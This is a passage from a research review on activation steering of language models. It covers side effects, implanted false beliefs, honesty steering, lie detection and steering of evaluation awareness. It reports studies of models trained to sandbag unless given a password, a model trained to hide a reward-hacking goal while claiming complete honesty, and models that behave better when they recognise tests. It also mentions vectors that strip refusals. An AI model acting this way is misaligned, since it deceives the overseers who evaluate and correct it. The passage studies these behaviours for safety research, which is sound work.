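The first k results count as significant. This procedure aims to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the significant results, instead of 5 per cent of all the tests.

A random-vector control tests whether an effect comes from the particular vector or from disturbing the activations at all, which the correction cannot show. The researcher draws a random direction, scales it to the length of the real vector, adds it at the same layer and measures the same behaviours. In Ong and colleagues' study, random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The median significant side effect of a real vector was about 30 times larger. But this check covered only six combinations and one random seed.

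A random direction is also a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a random vector hardly overlaps with any direction the model uses. A real steering vector comes from the model's own activations and is much more likely to. A stricter control for the edit that moves Australia's capital to Sydney would be a vector of the same length that changes an unrelated fact. If both vectors disturbed other answers equally, the new belief about Sydney would probably not be the cause.

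### Common effects with a shared pattern

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs had a significant side effect, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. The table gives some of the strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B.

| Steering towards | Changed behaviour | Change in score |
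|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Offering unrequested suggestions | +1.09 |
| Solving a customer's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what the user asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security checks to code | Offering unrequested suggestions | +0.92 |
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Writing punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

Most of these examples involve the model saying more or less than before. Across the whole matrix, a single pattern of elaboration against terseness explained about 64 per cent of the variance in all three models. In mathematical terms, much of the matrix resembles

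M_ij ≈ a_i b_j,

where a_i is how much steering behaviour i makes the model elaborate, and b_j is how strongly behaviour j responds to elaboration. Examples and unrequested suggestions have positive values of b, while minimal answers have negative ones.

Overlapping definitions do not seem to explain the pattern, although an answer with many suggestions can hardly be minimal. When Ong and colleagues scored unsteered answers on the same behaviours, the main pattern explained at most 10 per cent of the variance. Differences in answer length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the steering effects. About half of the significant side effects were mostly independent of the elaboration pattern, so checking whether a steered model has become more long-winded would catch many side effects but miss many others.

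A vector for a single fact could pick up the same pattern by accident. If the prompts that lead to "Sydney" contain more explanation than those that lead to "Canberra", the difference between their averages will reflect the amount of explanation as well as the city.

### Effects on stated uncertainty

One of the 67 behaviours is uncertainty disclosure, which means explicitly stating one's confidence, gaps in knowledge or reasons for doubt. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering it towards uncertainty disclosure made its answers less thorough. They did not test why the effects differ. A thorough answer may mention doubts along with everything else, while a model pushed to discuss its doubts may say less about the subject.

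A vector that seems unrelated to confidence can change how often the model expresses doubt, even if its knowledge stays the same. This matters for factual answers because people use stated doubt to decide what to check. But the score measures only whether the model mentions uncertainty, not whether it is uncertain about the right things, so an increase could make its answers either more or less reliable as a guide.

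The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but agreement with people is less certain. One researcher rated 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted, without seeing the judge's scores. The corrected ratings agreed closely enough with the judge's on only four behaviours, which did not include uncertainty disclosure.

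### Why similar vectors do not have similar effects

A common safety check compares steering vectors using their cosine similarity,

cos(v_i, v_j) = v_i · v_j / (|v_i| |v_j|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The idea is that a vector perpendicular to the one for refusal, for instance, should leave refusals alone.

Cosine similarity is the same whichever order the two vectors are in, but steering effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs, as thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure did.

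Suppose steering A raises B by 0.3 points, while steering B lowers A by 0.2. Any rule based only on their similarity has to make one prediction, c, for both effects. The total squared error,

(0.3 − c)² + (−0.2 − c)²,

is smallest at c = 0.05. Even this best prediction has the wrong sign for the second effect, and no improvement in how the similarity is calculated can fix that.

Ong and colleagues tried several versions of cosine similarity, and the best explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Opposite signs cannot be the only reason for this poor result, because most pairs that affected each other did so in the same direction. Similarity to the refusal vector was also not positively correlated with the measured effect on refusals. A near-zero cosine similarity between a belief vector and an honesty or refusal vector is therefore not good evidence that the belief vector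 is safe to use.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

A better forecast has to treat the behaviour being steered differently from the behaviour that might change. Ong and colleagues do this using only ordinary, unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 for each model. First they train a linear probe r_j, which estimates the judge's score for behaviour j from the activations at a later layer. Then they fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at this later layer from those at the layer where they would add the steering vector. The forecast is

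M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j.

W estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how much the result resembles behaviour j. Swapping the behaviours gives (W v_j) · r_i, which is generally a different number, so the two predicted effects can have opposite signs.

The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted would be largest, it gave the correct direction, up or down, for 68 to 78 per cent. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50 to 58 per cent. The forecasts also ranked side effects better than ordinary cosine similarity did in all six comparisons, significantly so in five.

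However, cosine similarity did nearly as well, correctly predicting the direction of 66 to 75 per cent of the effects it flagged as largest. The difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance on any one model. A clearer advantage of the new method is that it needs only a probe for a behaviour, so it works even when there is no usable steering vector.

Neither method is good at predicting the size of an effect, which depends mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to steering in general. The average of previously measured effects on each behaviour identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did, but calculating that average requires the steering experiments that the forecast avoids. The forecast is therefore better suited to deciding which behaviours to test first than to replacing the tests.

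### Comparing steering with prompting

Side effects might be acceptable if steering achieved something that simpler methods could not. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods, including many forms of activation steering as well as prompting and fine-tuning. The paper tested nearly all of them on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

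One of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures how clearly the answers express the intended concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and other qualities. The other three measure whether steering works in other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues calculate the loss on each metric j as

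D_j = (x_j(unsteered) − x_j(steered)) / s_j,

where s_j is the width of the metric's scale. (They reverse the sign for metrics such as bias, where a lower score is better.) The composite is the average of the 11 losses, so 0.10 means an average loss of 10 per cent of each scale.

On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which learns vectors for every layer and adjusts their strength at each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. The next table shows the trade-off for Gemma-2-9B on English prompts. All three scores in it run from 0 to 2.

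| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The third row is the basic steering method, which did worse than prompting on all three measures. For the last row, the researchers randomly assigned the training examples to the two groups before taking the difference. This keeps the vector closer to the model's real activations than a purely random direction would be. But two random groups have similar averages, so the vector can be very short, and the control is fair only if it has the same length as the steering vector it is compared with.

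Weighting the 11 metrics equally made little difference to the main comparison. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for each model. In over 99.8 per cent of these sets, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they drew weights that favoured only a few metrics, the figure was about 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

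Side effects also grew when the prompts were in other languages. On Gemma-2-2B, the basic method raised the concept score by 0.31 in English and by the same average amount in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, while fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A developer who tested this method only in English would have missed the larger side effects.

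SteerScope doesn't test whether a model keeps an edited belief after objections, an advantage SAKE showed over prompting. Prompting may therefore have fewer side effects but still be unsuitable for changing a belief.

### What the knowledge tests can detect

Two of SteerScope's metrics come close to measuring factual belief. One is MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the other is a version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses between a true statement and a plausible falsehood. Yang and colleagues gave the steered models 20 questions from each test for every concept.

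Some weak vectors improved the smaller model's MMLU score. Reversing these vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses, which suggests that the improvements depended on the direction of steering and not just on a small disturbance to the model. Such gains can also make a composite score misleading, because they can cancel losses on other tests even though both are unintended changes.

TruthfulQA contributes to the composite, but Yang and colleagues do not draw a separate conclusion about truthfulness from it. A lower TruthfulQA score would be hard to interpret, because a model that becomes confused and guesses between two options can fall toward 50% without having adopted any false belief.

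Neither test is likely to reveal much about an edit to one fact. Twenty general questions could detect widespread damage from steering, but probably none would be about Australia's government, so a model could keep its usual score while giving contradictory answers about Canberra.

### Entangled safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, examined whether improving one safety-related behaviour changes others, which they call entanglement. Their benchmark has 18 datasets on subjects including bias, flattery, reasoning and moral judgement. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with vectors intended to reduce refusals, bias or hallucinations. (Reducing refusals makes a model less safe, but it shows how easily someone could remove that protection.)

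They measure entanglement as

E = √( (1/n) Σ_d (y_d(steered) − y_d(unsteered))² ),

where the sum covers the n datasets outside the steered behaviour. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, which fits the definition of a side effect better than SteerScope's average does. But E can hide how the changes are distributed. If 16 scores all change by 0.10, E is 0.10. It is also 0.10 if one score changes by 0.40 and the other 15 stay the same, although the second case might be much more serious.

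All five methods caused substantial entanglement. In their standard setup, Siu and colleagues had already discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. A vector can therefore pass such a general check and still have side effects on particular subjects.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring certain brands, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76 per cent. Vectors that suppressed refusals often reduced the model's accuracy on simple moral questions, by up to 26 per cent.

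The hallucination vectors are the closest of these to belief editing. Some of their training examples used passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge, and the model was supposed to answer from the passage. In these cases, steering against hallucination means making the model rely less on what it has learned. The vectors had only modest success, and they also changed how often models agreed with left-wing or right-wing opinions. The shift ranged from 25 per cent to the right to 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model, so the size and direction found in one model may not hold for another.

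### Changes in wording and argument

Steering can also change how a model writes, even when the model gives the intended answer. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on 11 sets of two-option questions. One question was whether the model would prefer a million dollars today or a billion in a year.

To identify other changes, the researchers had a language model compare 288 steered answers with unsteered answers to the same questions and list the differences. One person reduced the model's 1,028 suggestions to 26 features. The researchers kept the 15 on which a human and the language model agreed reasonably well about how the text had changed. They dropped hedging because agreement on it was too low, so the study can't show whether steered answers sound less certain.

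Across three models, 11 sets of questions and 15 features, 424 of 495 comparisons (86 per cent) showed a significant change. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94 per cent of comparisons, contained more contradictions in 91 per cent and used more metaphors in 76 per cent. Changes in formality and the use of evidence were less consistent. Steering made answers less formal in 46 per cent of comparisons and more formal in 30 per cent. It reduced the use of evidence in 49 per cent and increased it in 33 per cent.

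Adarsh and colleagues found that steering made contradictions more common even though they were not trying to change a fact. They counted a contradiction when one answer contained statements that could not all be true. Contradictions were rare, appearing in fewer than 15 per cent of the pairs of answers they checked by hand. If a belief edit leads to contradictory answers, some of the contradictions may therefore come from steering itself rather than from competition between the old belief and the new one. Comparing the edit's effects with those of an unrelated vector of the same length would help separate these causes.

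Perplexity, the usual check for damaged text, can miss such changes. It measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and its correlation with each of the 15 features was at most 0.38. An answer can become less formal or offer less evidence and still be fluent.

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo the changes by adding a second vector:

h′ = h + αv_b + sβv_d.

Here v_b steers the behaviour and v_d represents a feature such as formality. The sign s is +1 to restore the feature or −1 to remove it, and β sets the strength of the correction. In tests on six features, the correction returned 78 per cent of the affected answers to their original score, and 93 per cent of the corrected answers kept the intended behaviour.

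These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers applied it only to answers where a feature had gone from absent to strong or the reverse, and they chose the weakest successful correction for each answer after seeing the results. Some cases were also much harder than others. Adding formality to Qwen's answers preserved the behaviour only 61 per cent of the time, and corrections for repetition succeeded only 48 per cent of the time. The researchers read 484 successfully corrected answers and found 74 per cent free of obvious defects.

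Making the correction perpendicular to the behaviour vector gave no clear benefit. In the middle layers, the two vectors were already nearly perpendicular, but steering the behaviour still changed the features. This supports Ong and colleagues' finding that the angle between two vectors poorly predicts whether they will interfere.

### From behaviours to single beliefs

The rates in these studies do not directly predict how often a belief edit would cause harm. An editor can specify at least some of a fact's consequences in advance, but there is no similar standard for what a behaviour includes. Ong and colleagues count it as a side effect when steering towards thoroughness leads a model to give more examples, although many people would consider that part of being thorough.

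A vector for one fact could have fewer side effects than a vector for a broad behaviour if the operator adds it only to relevant prompts, as SAKE does. But SAKE still disturbed many other answers about the edited subject. If the operator adds the vector to every prompt, as Ong and colleagues did, it could affect conversations unrelated to the fact.

The models are also small, with 2 to 12 billion weights. Larger models might recover better, as McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest for off-topic steering, but they might also have more knowledge and abilities that steering could disturb.

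Researchers could investigate this directly with Ong and colleagues' method. They could treat the vector for Sydney as another row of the matrix, add it at several strengths while the model answers the same 96 prompts, and score all 67 behaviours. Before running the test, they could use the existing probes to forecast which behaviours are most likely to change. The forecasts have so far been tested only on behaviour vectors, so comparing them with the measured effects would also show whether they work for facts.

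## Whether an altered model is still honest

If someone alters a model so that it names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its answer is false. Whether the answer is also dishonest depends on what the model represents as true after the change.

### Three cases behind the same answer

An altered model may believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and report that belief sincerely. It may instead name Sydney while still representing Canberra as the capital, so only its assertion has changed. Or it may believe the new claim and make up reasons for it when someone asks. The table shows what a researcher should expect to observe in each case.

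| Test | Belief changed, sincere report | Only the assertion changed | Belief changed, invented reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the capital | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Truth probe on "Sydney is the capital" | True | False | True |
| Planning a trip to the capital | Sydney | Canberra, at least sometimes | Sydney |
| Warning that a wrong answer would cause harm | Sydney | Often Canberra | Sydney |
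| Asking how the model knows | Cites what it learned with the claim, or admits it has no source | Gives reasons it represents as false | Gives reasons that neither its training nor the prompt supplied |

If the model is steered, the operator has to leave the vector on during these tests, because without it the model would go back to Canberra in all three cases. The probe should also read a later layer than the one where the operator adds the vector, or it may partly measure the vector itself.

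Inventing reasons does not make the model dishonest about the capital, since it still reports what it believes. But its explanation can be wrong about the world or about the model itself. The model might say that Sydney is the capital because the government moved there, which never happened. It might also say that it answered "Sydney" because of an encyclopaedia, when the vector was the actual cause.

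How a model is altered affects how much it has to invent when it explains its new belief. SDF documents include reasons, such as Dr Marconi's research on Fibonacci ratios, so a model that repeats them is reporting what it learned. A vector that favours "Sydney" over "Canberra" may supply no reasons, in which case the model would have to invent them.

### Showing that a model still knows the truth

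It is hard to show that only a model's assertions have changed, and not its beliefs, because this requires evidence that the model represents the right answer while giving a wrong one. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite* after they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model on maths problems unless the prompt contained a password. The wrong answers it gave without the password may have been lies, or the model may have believed them. Its beliefs may also have depended so much on the context that neither description fitted.

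Wang and colleagues ran three checks, all without the password. First, they showed the model its own solutions and asked whether they contained false statements. Its answers separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Second, they had the model write the user's next message. These messages called 77 per cent of incorrect solutions wrong, but also 40 per cent of correct ones. Third, they found that general training or prompting for honesty improved the model's maths, although neither had taught it any maths. They call this evidence significant but not definitive.

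Researchers could run similar checks on a model with an altered belief. If the model answers "Canberra" again after a general instruction to be honest, it must have retained that fact, because the instruction doesn't contain it. However, a steered model retains the old fact anyway, so this result would not show that it still treats Canberra as the capital.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can provide stronger evidence. If the reasoning relies on Canberra being Australia's capital but the answer is Sydney, the model is contradicting something it has just used. Cooney and colleagues applied a similar standard when they built 13 models to test lie detectors, checking each model's written reasoning for its hidden belief. They argue that many earlier test models don't meet this standard, which makes both the successes and the failures of lie detectors on those models hard to interpret.

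A lie detector trained on other lies cannot yet reliably test whether an altered model is honest. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely outperformed models that had only been prompted to look for lies.

### Steering a model towards honesty

If an edit makes a model say things it represents as false, a second vector might make it honest again. Ren and colleagues found that intervening on a model's representations could improve its honesty on MASK, their benchmark for whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (December 2025) tests a version that spreads the intervention over many layers.

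For each layer ℓ, the researchers compared activations from pairs of prompts designed to produce honest and dishonest behaviour, and used the single direction d_ℓ that best captured the differences. The residual stream at that layer becomes

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α_ℓ d_ℓ, with α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²).

Steering is strongest at layer μ, near the middle of the model, and weakens in earlier and later layers at a rate set by σ. The researchers compared this schedule with single-layer steering and no steering on seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

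Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8 without steering to 38.0 with the schedule. Single-layer steering had very different effects on the three other models in the table.

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Depth schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

A vector built to increase honesty can therefore reduce it when added at only one layer. In the two models where the researchers compared them, the schedule also beat other ways of distributing the same total strength, including an even spread. The paper reports in its abstract that the schedule beat single-layer steering in six of seven models, but in its conclusion it reports five of seven. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported the average for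 the whole benchmark, including that quarter.

The main experiments do not measure whether steering made the models less accurate or more likely to refuse. A model that refuses to answer doesn't contradict its belief, but it doesn't report it either. Steering one behaviour often changes others, so there is no reason to assume these unmeasured effects are small.

Wang and colleagues, however, found that honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning in five situations where Claude models lied. Their best fine-tuning method, training the model to answer honestly when users encouraged it to deceive, raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 per cent.

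These results don't directly contradict the gains on MASK, because the models and most of the situations were different. But they suggest that anyone who can retrain or prompt a model should try that before steering it. Those methods may have drawbacks too. Wang and colleagues note that a perfect "truth serum" might weaken a model's abilities or make it refuse harmless role-play.

### Reporting beliefs or sounding candid

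A vector made from honest and dishonest prompts could pick up a candid tone as well as a tendency to report beliefs. A model can sound candid without reporting its beliefs. Wang and colleagues studied one model whose developers had trained it to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. When a user asked whether it had hidden objectives and told it to be completely honest, the model replied that it strives for "complete honesty" and did not reveal the goal.

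Sounding more honest should not by itself raise a model's MASK score, because a judge converts each answer into a position on a specific claim. Wang and colleagues also tested the model on multiple-choice questions that it answered with a single letter, which leaves even less room for tone to affect the score.

A steering vector could make a model appear more honest on MASK just by changing the neutral answers that MASK takes as the model's beliefs, so that they match what the model says under pressure. Researchers can rule this out by also comparing the steered model's statements under pressure with the unsteered model's neutral answers.

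A harder problem is that most of an ordinary model's beliefs about simple facts are true, so a vector that pushed the model towards correct or conventional answers would look much like one that made it report its beliefs. Testing a model with an implanted false belief could separate these effects. Suppose a model has learned through SDF that cakes bake at 450°F, and a prompt gives it a reason to say 350°F. A vector that increases honesty should make the model say 450°F, while one that favours conventional answers should make it say 350°F. Neither study ran this test, so their results don't show that honesty steering would work as intended on a model with altered beliefs.

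### Whether wrong answers lead to dishonesty elsewhere

Altering a model on one subject could also make it dishonest about others. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, incorrect maths or bad medical advice. For comparison, they trained the same model on correct examples from each subject.

Models trained on wrong answers were usually less honest on MASK. When users asked for facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on incorrect maths and 56.9 after training on correct maths. For incorrect and correct medical advice, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. When the task was to produce disinformation, the score was 36.8 after training on insecure code and 71.2 after training on normal code. On this task, however, training on incorrect maths led to a higher honesty score than training on correct maths.

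A model's MASK score might fall even if the model doesn't lie more, because training on wrong answers could make its answers erratic and lead it to contradict itself by accident. Hu and colleagues therefore also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final output contradicts its reasoning and belief. The next table gives the percentage of deceptive responses, which was 26.9 before fine-tuning.

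| Training subject | Correct examples | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Maths | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Medical advice | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

The wrong examples led to more deception in every row, but some of the differences are small. Judging from the percentages, each model was tested on about 175 cases, so a difference of less than about 9 points could easily be chance. Only the difference between severely wrong and correct medical advice, at 12 points, is clearly larger than that. The consistent increase across subjects is better evidence than most of the individual comparisons.

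Hu and colleagues also mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data. With 1 per cent bad examples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on factual requests fell by 25 per cent relative to the original model, while Llama's fell by 8 per cent. On DeceptionBench, Llama's rate of deception did not rise steadily with the share of bad data. It was 25.7 per cent with no bad data, 30.6 per cent with 30 per cent bad data and 26.7 per cent with 50 per cent. Scores on general tests of knowledge, maths and coding hardly changed in the mixtures they tested.

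It is uncertain whether implanting one false fact would have the same effect. Hu and colleagues trained models to give many bad answers to users, often in areas where the model probably knew better. This could teach the model to behave like an assistant that misleads people. SDF documents present a false claim as ordinary knowledge, and the model often comes to accept it, so the training may not create a conflict between belief and answer that the model could generalise. Researchers could test this explanation by teaching the same false fact through bad answers in one model and SDF documents in another, then comparing the models' MASK scores on unrelated subjects.

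*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, May 2026) tests for an internal trace of this kind of training, but it can't show whether dishonesty spreads. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, using at most 800 examples per version. Simple probes could distinguish the two versions' activations almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.9997 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

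However, the probes scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of the questions. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more versions of the model on random sets of data that did not differ in honesty, and probes told them apart with scores of about 0.99 or higher. Fine-tuning evidently causes a detectable change whatever the data contain. The direction of this change was mostly different from the supposed honesty direction, but the probes' scores were so close to perfect that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to them.

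Zolfaghari then steered the models trained on correct answers along the supposed dishonesty direction. The results were noisy, with only 60 questions for each model and strength, and the rate of wrong answers did not rise steadily with strength. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 53 per cent without steering to 80 per cent at a strength of 1, but it also rose to 78 per cent at a strength of −1, which should have lowered it. Many of the steered outputs that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated words or fragments. The automatic scoring still classified such text as right or wrong, because nobody had filtered the full set of answers for fluency.

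Zolfaghari does not conclude from this what causes wrong answers, or claim that the models still knew the correct ones. The models' beliefs may have changed, or only their assertions.

### Choice blindness in people

People also give reasons for answers that someone else has altered. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when later reports were included.

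Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. People gave reasons for the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as for faces they had really chosen. Some named features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, and these could not have caused the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, which suggests that some memory of it remained.

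More recent evidence suggests that people may not be blind to the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, the participants correctly identified 84 per cent, including more than four in five of those they had not reported. Their pupils also widened, a sign of surprise or arousal, after swaps they did not report. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

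The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people viewed black-and-white photographs of faces. They later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils again widened. Some people in the original study therefore probably noticed more than they said, but the new results do not show that nearly all did.

When an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice, the person may have forgotten the original and sincerely make up a reason for the new one, like a model whose belief has changed. Or they may notice the swap and play along, like a model that has changed only what it asserts. Their explanation can sound the same in either case, so Grassi and colleagues needed evidence beyond what people said at the time.

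### Comparable experiments on language models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment for 15 language models. Each model chose the better response in each of 200 pairs written by AI assistants and explained why. Wu then calmly and falsely told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called a response unhelpful and repetitive, but then praised it for being focused and clear.

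Nine of the 15 models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. They were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak.

Wu then had the models state their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, which suggests that it had relied on its written reasons to detect the error. However, only four of the 15 models became significantly worse at detecting errors, and six noticed nearly every error with or without their reasons. Wu's general claim that detection depends on shallow text matching is therefore broader than the results support.

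The comparison with people is also limited because a model only had to read its original choice in the conversation to notice the swap, whereas a person in the original experiment had to remember a face. Some models may also have gone along with the user. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, they gave in at a median rate of 91 per cent.

A model can reject an altered answer without identifying it as altered, just as people can notice a swap without reporting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted answers that opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. The model sometimes returned to its own view but still said the planted text was its own.

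### Explanations with no earlier reason behind them

Sometimes the model had no hidden reason to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The transcript up to that point was the same in every run, so the model's internal state was also the same and could not have contained a different secret choice each time. Yet when the researchers later asked for the choice, the answers varied across the ten options. Once the model had named an option, its explanations supported that option.

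When the researchers put a secret choice into a model's context, the model gave that choice about 99.9 per cent of its answer probability. When they also supplied a reason in advance, the model recovered that reason. The models could therefore report a hidden choice and its reason when these existed, but when neither existed, they explained whatever answer they had produced.

A model that gives inconsistent answers may not be lying. If it is asked to choose an option secretly, then names option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, it has not lied about its choice, because it never had one. Likewise, if a model had no belief about when Australia's government supposedly moved to Sydney, giving different dates in separate conversations would be inconsistent but not necessarily dishonest.

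The same design would work for steered beliefs. A researcher could steer one group of runs towards Sydney without giving a reason, and add a specific reason to the context in another group. If the model gives the supplied reason in the second group but varying reasons in the first, that would be good evidence that it invented the varying ones. The invented reasons may also conflict with other information the model has learned. Ou (2026) reports in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* that reasoning models defended an altered account of what a user had asked for, and that the explanations they invented mostly blamed the user.

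An altered answer may persist partly because the model treats it as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models were less likely to change an answer when they could see that they had given it earlier. When the researchers attributed the same answer to another model, the model changed its answer 33 per cent of the time when it could see the earlier one and 31 per cent when it could not, which was not a statistically significant difference. A model might therefore keep giving a steered answer after the operator removes the vector. Relabelling that answer as another model's would show how much of the persistence comes from the model treating the answer as its own.

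## Steering a model's belief about whether it is being tested

As part of their safety checks, developers already steer a model's belief that it is being tested. To find out how safe a model is, evaluators put it in situations where it could do harm and count how often it does. If the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the count will be lower than in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore suppress the model's belief that it is being tested and count again.

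A model has to infer whether it is being tested from cues in each prompt, such as an implausible story or a multiple-choice format, whereas facts like the capital of Australia are stored in its weights. During a test, the model's belief that it is being tested is true, so suppressing it gives the model a false belief about its own situation.

### Why reading the model's remarks is not enough

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Some models openly say that they think they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to knowing it was being tested. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it withheld some results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, because the model often identified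 scenarios about blackmail, murder and financial crime as tests, which made its behaviour in them a poor guide to real situations.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up being tested without being asked only 2.3 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.5 did so 11.0 per cent of the time. Steering might suppress a model's recognition of a test even when the model doesn't mention it.

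### A model trained to act differently in tests

To check that steering works, researchers need a model whose behaviour under each belief they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built one in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. Their model adds type hints (labels stating what kind of data a piece of code handles) when it writes Python in a test, but leaves them out in ordinary use. They also taught the model to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Hua and colleagues' training documents came to roughly 90 million tokens.

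The steering vector comes from 16 pairs of short prompts. One pair contrasts "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and others contrast a live interaction with a testing scenario. The vector is the model's average activation on the ordinary-use prompts minus its average activation on the testing prompts. Adding it reduced the trained model's use of type hints in tests.

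Type hints are a useful measure because they have nothing to do with ethics. There is no obvious reason why a vector that made the model generally less careful about right and wrong would remove them. However, a damaged model might also leave them out, so their absence is informative only if the code is otherwise sound. Hua and colleagues also created the link between tests and type hints themselves. In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance how recognising a test affects behaviour, and this is what evaluators want to find out.

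### What Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

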